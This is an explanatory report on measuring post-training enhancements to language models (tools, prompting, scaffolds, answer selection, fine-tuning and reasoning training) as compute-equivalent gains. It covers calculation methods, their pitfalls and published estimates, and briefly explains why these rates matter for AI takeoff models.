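# Post-training enhancements as compute-equivalent gains in estimates of AI software progress

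## What are post-training enhancements and compute-equivalent gains?

A post-training enhancement is any technique that improves an AI model after its first, large round of training, without repeating that training. Examples include letting a chatbot search the web and telling it to work through a sum in steps. The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) measures such an improvement as the factor by which the original training computation would have had to increase to produce the same result. Davidson, Denain and colleagues introduced both terms in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). Forecasters of AI progress at the time tracked computing power, data and training algorithms, and gave little attention to what developers did with a model afterwards.

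### Training, compute and performance

These models are mostly large language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Pretraining is the first and traditionally the most expensive stage of building one. The developer runs the model on a huge body of general text and repeatedly adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gets better at predicting the next token. The resulting base model continues text well, but the developer has not yet trained it to follow instructions or use a browser.

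Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A rule of thumb is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For OPT-66B, Davidson and colleagues use 66 billion parameters and 280 billion tokens (140,000 training steps of 2 million tokens each), which gives about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Inference compute is the computation used to run the finished model. It grows with the length and number of answers, so a model uses more compute per question if it writes out its working than if it answers directly.

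Performance improves with training compute in a surprisingly regular way. During pretraining, developers track the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the text that actually came next. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss and E is a floor that no model can get below. The other two terms are the errors from having a finite model and a finite dataset, and they shrink as N and D grow. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to data. The fitted curve can be used to predict performance from training compute, or to estimate the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. The compute-equivalent gain depends on the second use. Scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of skills such as mathematics or coding,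 also tend to rise with training compute, though less smoothly than the loss falls.

Software progress is improvement in AI that comes from anything other than more computing hardware, such as a better architecture or cleaner data. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from the research organisation Epoch AI, explains it with a graph of capability against training compute. A better method shifts the line to the left, because the same capability now takes less compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better methods since a reference date. If a developer has methods three times as efficient as before and also uses four times the compute, its effective compute has grown twelvefold. Pretraining efficiency is a narrower term for how little training compute a base model needs to reach a given level of performance.

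Multiplying like this assumes that a better method helps by the same factor at every scale, which Epoch AI acknowledges is too simple. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the advantage of the Transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, over the older LSTM grew from about 6 times at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Effective compute is still a useful shorthand, but a single efficiency figure is specific to the scale at which it was measured.

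### Five types of enhancement

Davidson and colleagues sort post-training enhancements into five types. Tool enhancements teach a model to use outside software. For example, a chatbot might look up today's train times on the web instead of relying only on its training text. Prompting enhancements change the text that goes into the model. For example, a user might add "think step by step" to a maths question or paste in a similar problem with its solution.

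A scaffold, or harness, is a program around a model that organizes its steps, memory and tools, and coordinates copies of it. In many coding assistants, the scaffold has the model split a job into parts and write some code, then runs the code and returns any error message to the model for another attempt. Solution choice means generating several candidate answers and picking one to submit. The simplest version is a majority vote. If fifty attempts at a sum give 5 and twenty give 4, the system submits 5.

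Data enhancements provide more or better data for fine-tuning, a further round of training that uses far less data than pretraining. For example, a typical chatbot answers a request instead of just continuing the text, as a base model might, largely because its developer fine-tuned it on human demonstrations of following instructions.

The types overlap in practice, since a scaffold often generates several candidate solutions as well. They also differ in when they use compute. Fine-tuning uses it once, typically less than 1% of what pretraining took in the cases that Davidson and colleagues surveyed. A new prompt needs no training, but a long prompt or a hundred candidate answers adds to the inference compute every time. AI developers commonly use "post-training" only for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but the 2023 survey also includes enhancements that leave every parameter of the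 model unchanged.

Reasoning training became prominent after that survey, when OpenAI released o1 in 2024. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* calls o1 the first reasoning model and names GPT-4o as its likely predecessor. OpenAI trained o1 to work through a long chain of thought before it answers, first by fine-tuning on worked examples of reasoning and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts.

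Reasoning training counts as a post-training enhancement because the developer does not repeat the pretraining. It has something in common with data enhancements and "think step by step" prompts, but it differs somewhat from earlier enhancements. The trained model produces much longer outputs, which makes it hard to separate the effect of better training from that of higher inference compute. It also has broader benefits than many earlier enhancements, which helped only with a narrow set of tasks, while Epoch AI saw reasoning training improve results on most of the benchmarks it checked.

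### One unit for unlike improvements

Suppose a web browser adds ten points to a model's score on a factual quiz, a new prompt adds ten points on a mathematics test, and a text-retrieval system makes the model 10% better at predicting text. We can't rank the three improvements from these figures alone. Even within one test, points are not comparable. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, point out that going from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is far more impressive than going from 89% to 94%. Both gains are five points, but the first removes nearly all of the remaining errors, while the second removes fewer than half.

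Training compute makes a good common unit because more of it tends to help with nearly everything. Davidson and colleagues convert an improvement into training compute in four steps:

1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with compute C, without the enhancement. The training has to be compute-optimal, meaning that C is the least compute that could have reached p.
2. Measure the performance p* of a model trained optimally with the same compute C, this time with the enhancement.
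3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p*, again with optimal training.
4. Divide. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

In the paper's toy example, the enhanced model performs as well as an unenhanced model trained with five times the compute, so the gain is 5. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a model trained with 10²³ FLOP scores 40% on a mathematics test, or 55% with a calculator. If a model without a calculator would need 5 × 10²³ FLOP of training to score 55%, the gain is 5 × 10²³ divided by 10²³, or 5. The scores are used only to find how much training compute would match the enhancement. An enhancement that does nothing has a gain of 1, and one that makes the model worse has a gain below 1.

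The extra training in step 3 is hypothetical. It means more pretraining on the same kind of general data, with no training specifically for the test. Step 3 is also the hardest step, because researchers rarely train a larger model just for this comparison. They usually have to estimate C′ from existing models or a fitted curve.

Researchers were holding performance fixed and comparing compute before the term "compute-equivalent gain" existed. Computer scientists have long judged sorting methods by how much computation they need to sort a list, and Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, applied the same approach to neural networks. Their baseline was AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the modern wave of interest in neural networks. They trained later architectures until each matched AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, and counted the operations this took. By 2019, the most efficient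 architecture needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had.

They also made an estimate that they called more speculative. Efficiency had risen 25-fold by 2018 and the compute used in the largest experiments had risen 300,000-fold, so they estimated that effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold. They interpreted this figure with the same thought experiment as step 3, imagining that the training of 2012 models was scaled up until the models reached 2018 abilities.

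A closer precedent is *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023), which studied how performance grows with compute in video games, where scores don't rise evenly with skill. In the game StarPilot, a player needs some skill at aiming and dodging to reach an average score of 5 or 10, but little more to reach 15 or 20. A graph of raw scores therefore reflects quirks of the game as well as the model's progress.

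They measured performance in units of compute. A model's "intrinsic performance" is the minimum compute needed to train a model of any size, within a given family, to the same result. Davidson and colleagues cite this as a similar approach to theirs. Measured against the family of unenhanced models, the enhanced model has an intrinsic performance of C′ and the plain one has C, so the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

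Compute-equivalent gain can also measure changes to pretraining. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* uses it this way on a scaled-down version of GPT-2, where a gain of 2 means reaching the same loss with half the compute. The measure is appealing because it puts a prompting trick and a new architecture on one scale, but this also makes it tempting to read too much into the comparison.

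A gain of 5 on one benchmark means that an enhancement improved performance there about as much as five times the training compute would, not that it improved the model that much overall. Davidson and colleagues warn that more pretraining improves many skills at once, while an enhancement may improve only one. For example, Toolformer is a fairly small language model that its developers trained to use several tools, including a calculator and a translation system. Davidson and colleagues put its gain above 20 on mathematics benchmarks, but its translation did not improve significantly, even though it could use the translation system. A compute-equivalent gain should therefore always be reported with the benchmark used to measure it. Averaging over many benchmarks would help, but the average would depend on which ones were chosen.

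### Why the rate matters for takeoff models

A takeoff model is a quantitative model of how fast AI improves once AI does much of the research on AI. The central worry is a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI software, which makes the systems more capable of improving it further, without extra chips. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill include post-training enhancements, training algorithms and synthetic data in the software that drives this loop.

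In the simplest version of such a model, whether the loop speeds up depends only on r, the returns to software research. This is the number of times software's compute efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and progress accelerates if it is above 1. To estimate r, a modeller needs to know how fast software improved in the past, so any improvement left out of that rate is also left out of r.

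A hypothetical example, made up for this report, shows how much post-training enhancements can change r. Suppose research effort doubled while pretraining became three times as efficient. Tripling is about 1.6 doublings, so r is about 1.6. If post-training enhancements added another factor of two over the same period, software improved sixfold and r is about 2.6.

The usual source for the past rate is a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, which MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) calls the canonical one. Using more than 200 text-prediction evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, or fell roughly threefold a year. That rate covers only base models, since they state that they leave out post-training enhancements, including chain-of-thought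 prompting, better fine-tuning and search methods.

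## How is a compute-equivalent gain calculated, and when does the calculation fail?

Researchers have three main ways to estimate how much training compute a plain model would need to match an enhanced one. They can compare two existing models, fit a straight line to the scores of several, or fit an S-shaped curve.

### Two curves and two gains

Let P0(C) be the score of a plain model trained with compute C, and P1(C) the score of the same model with the enhancement. Suppose we plot both scores against the logarithm of compute, so that equal distances along the axis represent equal multiples of compute.

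The definition in the previous section starts from the enhanced model and moves right, at the same height, until it meets the plain curve. We can call the result the upward gain, because it is the extra compute that the plain model needs:

Upward gain at C = C′/C, where P0(C′) = P1(C)

We could also start from the plain model and move left until we meet the enhanced curve. This gives the downward gain, the compute that the enhanced model can do without:

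Downward gain at C = C/C″, where P1(C″) = P0(C)

Davidson and colleagues use the upward gain but consider the downward one equally valid. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* uses the downward gain, defining a function f(C) such that the better method, trained with compute C/f(C), matches the older method trained with compute C.

Both gains are the horizontal distance between the curves, measured at different heights. The upward gain at C is also the downward gain at C′, because both compare a plain model trained with C′ to an enhanced model trained with C. The two gains therefore agree at every scale only if the distance is the same at C, at C′, at the next step up and so on. For two steadily rising curves, this means they are parallel on the logarithmic axis. If the curves aren't parallel, the gains may still agree at a single value of C by coincidence.

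Suppose a plain model gains 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute, an enhanced one gains 20, and at some compute level C the enhanced model is 20 points ahead. The plain model needs two tenfold increases to catch up, so the upward gain is 100. The enhanced model needs only one tenfold cut to fall to the plain model's score at C, so the downward gain is 10. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt leads the model to write out its reasoning, usually helps larger models more. For enhancements like this, the upward gain will be larger than the downward gain.

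### A bound from two existing models

The simplest way to estimate the gain without fitting a curve of performance against compute is to find a small model that, with the enhancement, outperforms a larger model from the same family without it. Matching that performance without the enhancement would take more training compute than the larger model used, so the gain is at least the larger model's training compute divided by the smaller model's.

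Davidson and colleagues apply this to PaLM, a family of Google language models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. On GSM8K and MAWPS, two sets of math word problems, chain-of-thought prompting improved PaLM-62B more than scaling it to 540 billion parameters did. Google trained every PaLM model on 780 billion tokens, so training compute is proportional to the number of parameters. The gain is 540/62, or about 9.

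This method can only give ratios between models in the same family. The ratios between the three PaLM models are about 8, 9 and 67, so if the true gain for PaLM-62B were 30, we would still report "at least 9". On a task that involves joining letters from several words, PaLM-8B with a chain of thought beat PaLM-540B without one, so the gain was above 67. The improvement was smaller on other mathematics benchmarks than on GSM8K and MAWPS.

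If the enhanced model falls only slightly short of the larger one, Davidson and colleagues use the ratio as a rough estimate instead of a bound. When several pairs of models are available on one benchmark, they normally keep the highest figure. This makes sense if every pair gives a lower bound on the same gain, because the highest lower bound is the tightest. But the true gain may differ between an 8B model and a 62B model, in which case the highest figure is the gain at the scale where the enhancement did best.

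### A straight line

With a few plain models of different sizes, we can fit a line to their scores:

P0(C) = a + b log₁₀ C

Here b is the number of points that the plain model gains from each tenfold increase in compute. If the enhancement adds d points, the plain model has to climb d points along this line, which takes d/b tenfold increases. Therefore:

CEG = 10^(d/b)

Davidson and colleagues apply this method to process supervision. In the system they consider, one model generates many solutions to a mathematics problem and a second model, the verifier, picks the best one. Outcome supervision trains the verifier on whether the final answer was right. Process supervision trains it on people's judgments of each reasoning step, so it isn't trained to favor a bad argument that happened to end in the right number.

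Lightman and colleagues compared outcome supervision with process supervision in 2023. With outcome supervision, a model with roughly 200 times more pretraining compute scored 72%, while the smaller model scored 52%. Process supervision added about 8 points to the smaller model's score. If a 20-point gain requires 200 times as much compute, an 8-point gain requires 200^(8/20), or about 8, times as much. In the formula, b is about 8.7 points per tenfold increase in compute.

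Using a line is relatively safe here because the target of about 60% lies between the two measured scores. But two points always fit a line perfectly, so we can't use them to check whether the line is right. The inputs are also rough. By this report's arithmetic, the gain would be about 5 if the improvement were 6 points and about 14 if it were 10 points.

The result is sensitive to d and b because d/b is an exponent. In this table, also calculated for this report, the improvement stays at 20 points and only the slope of the plain curve changes.

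| Points per tenfold compute (b) | CEG for a 20-point improvement | Effect of one more point on the CEG |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | multiplies it by 1.12 |
| 10 | 100 | multiplies it by 1.26 |
| 5 | 10,000 | multiplies it by 1.58 |

Halving the slope b squares the estimated gain, so an error in b that looks minor on a graph of scores can change the estimate by orders of magnitude.

In one real case, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, made the Minerva models by training the PaLM models further on web pages and scientific papers, cleaned in a way that kept the mathematical notation intact. On MATH, a set of school mathematics problems, the plain PaLM models scored 1.5%, 4.4% and 8.8%, from smallest to largest. Minerva 8B scored 14.1% from this fine-tuning alone.

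Minerva 8B therefore beat a plain model 67 times its size, so the compute-equivalent gain is at least 67. Davidson and colleagues also fitted a line, which gave an estimate of 1,700. The formula provides a rough check. PaLM gained 7.3 points over a 67-fold increase in size, or about 4 points per tenfold increase. Minerva 8B scored 12.6 points above PaLM-8B, which implies a gain of 10^(12.6/4), or about 1,400.

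The fitted value of 1,700 is consistent with the lower bound of 67. But I wouldn't put much weight on it, because the fit relies on an imaginary PaLM with about 25 times the compute of the largest real one. PaLM's scores also don't lie on a straight line. The slope between the two smaller models gives about 7,300, and the slope between the two larger ones gives about 500 (this report's arithmetic). Davidson and colleagues think that some of their fitted Minerva figures look implausibly high and that the line probably doesn't describe how the scores grow.

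### A sigmoid

A percentage can't fall below zero or rise above 100, so a straight line must eventually fail. Scores on many benchmarks follow an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, which is flat at first, then steep, then flat again near the top. A line fitted only to the flat beginning underestimates how quickly the plain model would improve with more compute, and so overestimates the gain. This may well have happened with Minerva, since no PaLM model reached 10% on MATH.

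To estimate the gain from reasoning training, Epoch AI fitted a sigmoid to the training compute and benchmark scores of one family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series. It then found the pretraining compute at which the curve reaches a reasoning model's score, and divided that by the training compute of the corresponding model without reasoning training.

In the simplest version, with no allowance for lucky guesses, the curve is

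P0(C) = 1/(1 + e^(−k(log₁₀ C − m)))

where m sets the midpoint and k the steepness. On this curve, the log-odds of a correct answer, ln(p/(1 − p)), rise in a straight line with log compute. The formula from the previous method still works if we measure d in log-odds instead of points and replace b with k.

This makes the gain from each percentage point depend on the starting score. Suppose k is 1, so a tenfold increase in compute takes a model from 50% to 73%. Going from 50% to 60% is then a gain of about 2.5, from 80% to 90% about 6.5, and from 90% to 99% about 250 (this report's arithmetic). This is partly reasonable, since the last few questions are often the hardest. But near the top of a benchmark, the result can depend on a handful of questions, some of which may have wrong answer keys. A perfect score has no finite compute equivalent.

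Dividing by the plain model's actual compute also causes a problem when that model already scores above the fitted curve, perhaps because its developer used better data. The calculation then gives the model a gain above 1 even without an enhancement. Using the curve to estimate the compute for both scores, with and without the enhancement, would avoid this.

### When more compute barely helps

A large gain can mean that the enhancement raises the score a lot (a large d) or that extra pretraining raises this particular score very little (a small b). Both have the same effect in the formula, so it's impossible to distinguish them from the size of the gain alone.

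Fine-tuning PaLM 8B to produce Minerva 8B improved its scores by similar amounts on two benchmarks, 12.6 points on MATH and 12.1 points on GSM8K, according to the scores in Lewkowycz and colleagues. But plain PaLM went from 4.1% to 56.5% on GSM8K as it grew from 8B to 540B parameters. That is about 29 points per tenfold increase in parameters, compared with about 4 points on MATH. The formula therefore gives a gain of about 2.6 on GSM8K and about 1,400 on MATH (this report's arithmetic), and nearly all of that difference comes from how plain PaLM scales on the two benchmarks.

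If the plain curve is flat below the enhanced score, no matching compute C′ exists, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* treats the gain as undefined. The calculation also fails if the curve slopes downwards. When Davidson and colleagues calculated the gain from chain-of-thought prompting on Aqua, a set of algebra questions, their plain 175B model did worse than their plain 52B model. The fitted line therefore sloped downwards and gave a gain of 0.05, as if the prompt were equivalent to cutting training compute by 95%. They call this estimate meaningless, and the prompt actually improved the 175B model's score by more than 10 points.

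Some tasks are impossible for a bare model, no matter how much compute was used to train it. A language model that only outputs text can't operate laboratory equipment or play Minecraft, but a scaffold can connect it to the robot or the game. The bare model scores zero at every scale, so no increase in training compute would match the scaffold's improvement, and the compute-equivalent gain can't be calculated. This is why Davidson and colleagues give no figure for many of the scaffolds they describe. They suggest comparing one scaffold with another instead, or using tasks that a bare model can also attempt, such as short programming problems. Either approach would give a number, but the first would measure the gain over an older scaffold, not over the bare model.

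Epoch AI notes that even when the curve reaches the enhanced score, the compute it gives may be a "purely fictional hypothetical", because there isn't enough text in the world for a pretraining run many orders of magnitude larger than today's. Developers could add synthetic data, but this would probably change the curve. An estimated gain of a million is therefore not a forecast of what a million times more pretraining would achieve.

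### When the models don't match

The definition assumes that every model used its compute as well as possible, but PaLM did not. PaLM-540B was trained on about 1.4 tokens per parameter, while Hoffmann and colleagues' work on compute-optimal training recommends around 20. A smaller model trained on much more text would have made better use of the same compute. The larger plain model was therefore weaker than its compute would suggest, which makes the small enhanced model look better by comparison.

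Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, with the constants given in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, gives a rough idea of the size of this error. It implies that an optimally trained model would match PaLM-540B's loss with about a quarter of PaLM-540B's compute, and PaLM-62B's loss with about three quarters of PaLM-62B's. The step between the two models is then equivalent to only about a threefold increase in compute, so the bound of 9 for chain-of-thought prompting drops to about 3. This report's calculation is crude because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the law to other models, and two models with the same loss may not be equally good at word problems.

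Davidson and colleagues were aware of the problem and made a second estimate in an appendix. They used results from Lanham and colleagues (2023), who had tested newer models on eight datasets with and without a chain of thought. Davidson and colleagues expected these models to be less undertrained than PaLM. They drew a line between the plain 52B and 175B models and calculated the gain at 52B, assuming that both models had seen the same number of tokens.

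| Dataset | Gain from chain of thought |
|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 2 |
| OpenBookQA | 1.7 |
| ARC (challenge) | 1.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 1.4 |
| ARC (easy) | 1.4 |
| LogiQA | 1.3 |
| MMLU | 1.2 |
| Aqua | 0.05 (meaningless) |

These are far below 9. But the two estimates differ in more than the models' training. Most of these datasets involve less mathematics than GSM8K, and a chain of thought helps most with mathematics. The calculation failed on Aqua, the one clearly mathematical dataset. So the second estimate shows that 9 is not typical, but we can't tell from it how much of the 9 was due to undertraining.

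Comparing models from different families causes similar problems. Two of the 13 estimates in the survey by Davidson and colleagues do this. One compares Orca, a fine-tuned 13B model, with ChatGPT, which has a different architecture and different training data. OpenAI hadn't published ChatGPT's training compute, so Davidson and colleagues guessed that it was between 4 and 24 times Orca's and used a middle value of about 10.

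For recent models, it can be unclear which plain model is the right comparison. Epoch AI wasn't sure whether OpenAI had built o3 on GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. To estimate a gain for Anthropic's Claude, it had to assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with some reasoning training. It also had too few data points to fit a curve for the Qwen, DeepSeek or Grok families, and no compute estimates for Gemini.

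Even within a single family, a developer's newer models usually have both more compute and better pretraining methods, so some of the improvement along the fitted curve comes from the methods. This makes the curve too steep and the estimated gain too small. The error with PaLM is in the opposite direction, so we can't assume that published gains are too high.

### Scale and the choice of benchmark

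A gain measured on a small model may not hold for a large one. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, for example, grew with compute. Extrapolating the curves to larger models is risky even with many data points. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* combines several improvements and estimates a total gain of 3,360 at 2023 compute levels. If the gap between the two architectures' slopes is 25% smaller or larger, with the curve held fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranges from 485 to 35,860. The fits were very close to the data, so a good fit at small scale does little to show that an extrapolation is reliable.

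Scale also affects the yearly rate calculated from a series of gains. The same paper describes a hypothetical series of ever larger Transformers that all use the same improvement, a mixture-of-experts design. Their gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, only because the models get larger, while their gain over ordinary Transformers stays at 2. A rate of progress is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the baseline.

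Davidson and colleagues calculated each gain at the scale used in the original paper. If most enhancements help larger models more, a technique tested on a large model will look better than an equally useful one tested on a small model.

Researchers choose the benchmarks for their own techniques and have an obvious reason to pick tasks on which those techniques do well. They are also more likely to include a larger plain model for comparison if their enhanced model beats it, and without that larger model there is often no way to calculate a gain. As a result, the techniques with estimates are probably not a representative sample, and the highest estimates may come from benchmarks on which plain models scale badly.

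### What a controlled experiment takes

Davidson and colleagues describe an experiment that would fix most of these problems. Researchers would train one family of models at several sizes, each compute-optimally. They would test every size with and without the enhancement on benchmarks chosen in advance, then fit a curve to each set of scores. I would add that the largest model should score at least as well without the enhancement as the model of interest does with it, so that the gain can be estimated without extrapolating.

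Training each model optimally is the most compute-intensive part of the calculation. For each of its architectures, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* describes a search over eight learning rates at each of 11 model widths. A more thorough search might still have improved the LSTMs and narrowed their gap with the Transformers. The paper's largest Transformer had only 29 million parameters, and such a search quickly becomes impractical for larger models.

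*Scale or Reason?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a controlled test of a post-training enhancement. It covers reasoning distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the worked reasoning of a larger "teacher". The researchers gave the same prompts to the teacher, Qwen3-235B, with its reasoning mode on and off. This produced two versions of each training example, one with a long chain of reasoning and one with just an ordinary answer. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes on one version or the other.

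The main training set had 1.3 million examples on general subjects, and a second had 300,000 on mathematics. The tests covered 18 benchmarks, and three other language models voted on whether each answer was correct. Since the teacher and the prompts were the same, any difference between two students of the same size should come from the reasoning text.

At equal model size, reasoning gave the better result in 28 of 40 comparisons. The table shows average scores on open-ended mathematics after general training. The last column is this report's own calculation. It uses the formula 10^(d/b), with a slope b of about 25 points per tenfold increase in size, and assumes that the base models were all pretrained on the same amount of data.

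| Student size | Ordinary answers | Reasoning | Implied gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 17.7 | 22.4 | 1.5 |
| 1.5B | 24.1 | 43.7 | 6 |
| 3B | 39.9 | 55.4 | 4 |
| 7B | 45.0 | 66.3 | 7 |
| 14B | 53.6 | 74.7 | 7 |

The 3B, 7B and 14B figures are extrapolations, because no student trained on ordinary answers scored above 53.6. Interpolating between neighbouring scores instead of using the fitted line gives an upward gain of about 4 for the 1.5B student, down from 6. For the 14B student, it gives a downward gain of about 5, compared with the fitted line's upward gain of 7. A gain of roughly 4 to 7 therefore seems reasonable for students of 1.5B and above on this kind of task.

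The gain doesn't carry over to other tasks. On general multiple-choice questions, reasoning lowered the 0.5B student's score by 6.1 points, so its compute-equivalent gain was below 1. The choice of training data also mattered. After training on mathematics alone, reasoning raised the 3B student's score by 12 points on open-ended mathematics but lowered it by 11 points on general open-ended questions.

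Boizard and colleagues mainly asked a different question, whether someone with a fixed budget should train a student on reasoning or train a larger student on ordinary answers. Reasoning examples are 5 to 20 times longer, so training on them takes more compute. On general multiple-choice questions, a 7B student trained on ordinary answers did about as well as a 3B reasoning student that took five times as much compute to train. On open-ended mathematics, it matched a 1.5B reasoning student that took 1.6 times as much.

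They conclude that ordinary answers are usually the better use of compute, and that reasoning is competitive only on open-ended tasks and with students of at least 7B parameters. The paper is not entirely consistent on the last point, since one passage says that no reasoning student matched an ordinary one at equal training compute, while another says that reasoning students of 7B and above reach the efficient frontier on open-ended tasks. A smaller replication with a different teacher and Gemma 3 students supported the main findings.

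This result seems to conflict with a gain of 4 to 7, but the two count training compute differently. Boizard and colleagues count only the fine-tuning run and leave out the compute used to pretrain the base model, which makes sense for a company that downloads its base models. A compute-equivalent gain is measured in pretraining compute, and pretraining a 7B model takes more than twice as much as pretraining a 3B model on the same data. Fine-tuning usually takes a tiny fraction of the compute of either pretraining run, so including pretraining would favour the smaller reasoning student.

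The experiment also falls short of the ideal in three ways. It used existing base models, so it didn't control whether their pretraining was compute-optimal. The students learned from a much larger teacher, whose training isn't counted in the totals, and a developer that already has the best model has no such teacher. The reasoning students wrote answers 7 to 15 times longer than those of ordinary students of the same size, so part of their advantage comes from using more inference compute per question.

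## How large are the gains from tools, prompts, scaffolds, answer selection and fine-tuning?

The widest set of estimates is still the 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues, who took scores from other researchers' papers and ran no experiments of their own. Most of those papers tested long-surpassed models such as GPT-3 and PaLM, so the survey is now a historical baseline. Most of its compute-equivalent gains were above 5, and many were above 20. In a shorter summary, they put the typical range at 5 to 30 on the benchmarks relevant to each technique.

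The table gives some of their estimates. The one-time cost is fine-tuning compute as a share of pretraining compute. The inference cost is inference compute as a multiple of what the model used before the enhancement, so 1 means no change.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (calculator, search and other tools) | above 20 on facts, mathematics and dates; none on translation | 0.1% | 1 |
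| WebGPT (web browser) | about 13 on long-form questions | 0.01% | 1 |
| Retrieval of similar text | 43 on one dataset, 8 to 17 on another, almost none on two more | under 3.3% | under 1.1 |
| Few-shot prompting (solved examples in the prompt) | above 26 on SuperGLUE; about 2 on two other benchmarks | 0 | 5 to 50 |
| Verifier choosing among 100 answers | above 26 on math word problems | 0.05% | 200 |
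| Learning from a teacher model (Orca) | about 10 | 2.5% | 1 |
| Self-generated coding data | above 22 | 0.04% | 1 |
| InstructGPT (human demonstrations and ratings) | above 3,900 on rater preference; above 130 on three language benchmarks; little or none on many others | 0.31% | 1 |

These figures leave out human labour, which can be considerable. For the process supervision described in the previous section, people labelled 800,000 reasoning steps. At five seconds a label, that is more than 1,100 hours of work (this report's arithmetic), although the fine-tuning took about 0.001% of the pretraining compute. The inference figure for WebGPT is also probably too low, because the model has to process the web pages it opens.

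As with PaLM, the range of models in each experiment limits several of these measured gains. In the experiments on retrieval, the verifier, self-generated coding data and InstructGPT's three best language benchmarks, the smallest enhanced model beat the largest unenhanced one. The largest gain that could have been measured was 22 in the coding experiment and 43 in the retrieval experiment, so we can't tell from the table whether retrieval is a better technique than self-generated data.

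### Retrieval, verifiers and self-written puzzles

In 2021, Borgeaud and colleagues built a database of short passages to add retrieval to an existing model. As the model predicts a text, the system looks up the stored passages most similar to the preceding text and feeds them to the model. They fine-tuned the model to use these passages on about 3% of the original training data and increased the number of parameters by less than 10%.

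On C4, a collection of web text, a model with 425 million parameters and retrieval predicted the text better than a plain model with 7.5 billion, a roughly 17-fold gain. On Wikitext103, which consists of Wikipedia articles, even a 172-million-parameter model with retrieval beat the 7.5-billion one. On two other datasets, retrieval made almost no difference. This variation is roughly what we should expect, since retrieval only helps if the database holds something close to the text being predicted.

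The verifier comes from Cobbe and colleagues' 2021 work on GSM8K, the math word problems from the previous section. They had a model write 100 solutions to each of 7,500 training problems and marked each solution right or wrong. They then fine-tuned a copy of the model to predict those marks. On a new problem, the original model writes 100 solutions, the verifier rates them, and the system submits the highest-rated one. Writing 100 solutions and rating all 100 accounts for the 200-fold increase in inference compute.

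With a verifier, a model with 6 billion parameters beat one with 175 billion, even though Cobbe and colleagues had fine-tuned the larger model on the same training problems. The compute-equivalent gain of 26 is therefore on top of ordinary fine-tuning, which makes it more impressive than the same gain over a base model.

AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, takes answer selection much further. It writes many candidate programs, discards those that fail the example tests in the problem statement, and submits a few of the rest. A model with 300 million parameters and a million candidates per problem beat a model with 9 billion parameters and a thousand candidates. The larger model took about 100 times as much compute to train, so the thousandfold increase in candidates gave a compute-equivalent gain above 100.

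With self-generated data, the extra computation comes before anyone uses the model. Haluptzok and colleagues (2022) had a model write programming puzzles and solutions, ran each solution in a Python interpreter, and fine-tuned the model on those that worked. The improved model could then write more puzzles. Fine-tuning the smallest GPT-Neo model (125 million parameters) on a million of these examples improved performance more than moving up to the largest (2.7 billion).

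The interpreter matters a great deal because it filters out wrong solutions. In a separate experiment, a small model that learned from a larger model's solutions improved its score from 7.5% to 21.5% without this filtering, and to 38.2% with it. Relying on the interpreter also limits the method to tasks where a program can check the answer. The gain of 22 was measured against plain models with no fine-tuning for coding, and Davidson and colleagues expected a smaller gain over a stronger baseline.

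### Why the gain varies so much

Gains vary between tasks, most simply because an enhancement has to supply something the model lacks and the task needs. Toolformer, with fewer than 7 billion parameters, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on arithmetic, factual knowledge and questions about dates, where a calculator, a search engine or a calendar helps directly. On question answering, it beat the smaller OPT-66B but not GPT-3, for a compute-equivalent gain above 7. The gain also depends on how steeply the plain model's scores rise with compute, as the comparison of Minerva on MATH and GSM8K showed.

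InstructGPT's figure of 3,900, by contrast, comes from a test of which answers human raters preferred, and OpenAI had trained the model for almost exactly that. Davidson and colleagues call the metric "overly optimistic" for this reason. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 human demonstrations of following instructions. It then trained a second model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and used those predictions to improve the first model by reinforcement learning.

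The 3,900-fold figure is also the product of two lower bounds. Fine-tuning on demonstrations improved the ratings more than a 30-fold increase in model size did, and reinforcement learning then improved them more than a 130-fold increase did. No two models in the experiment differed in size by a factor of 3,900. Multiplying the bounds assumes that the two gains combine without loss, which nobody tested.

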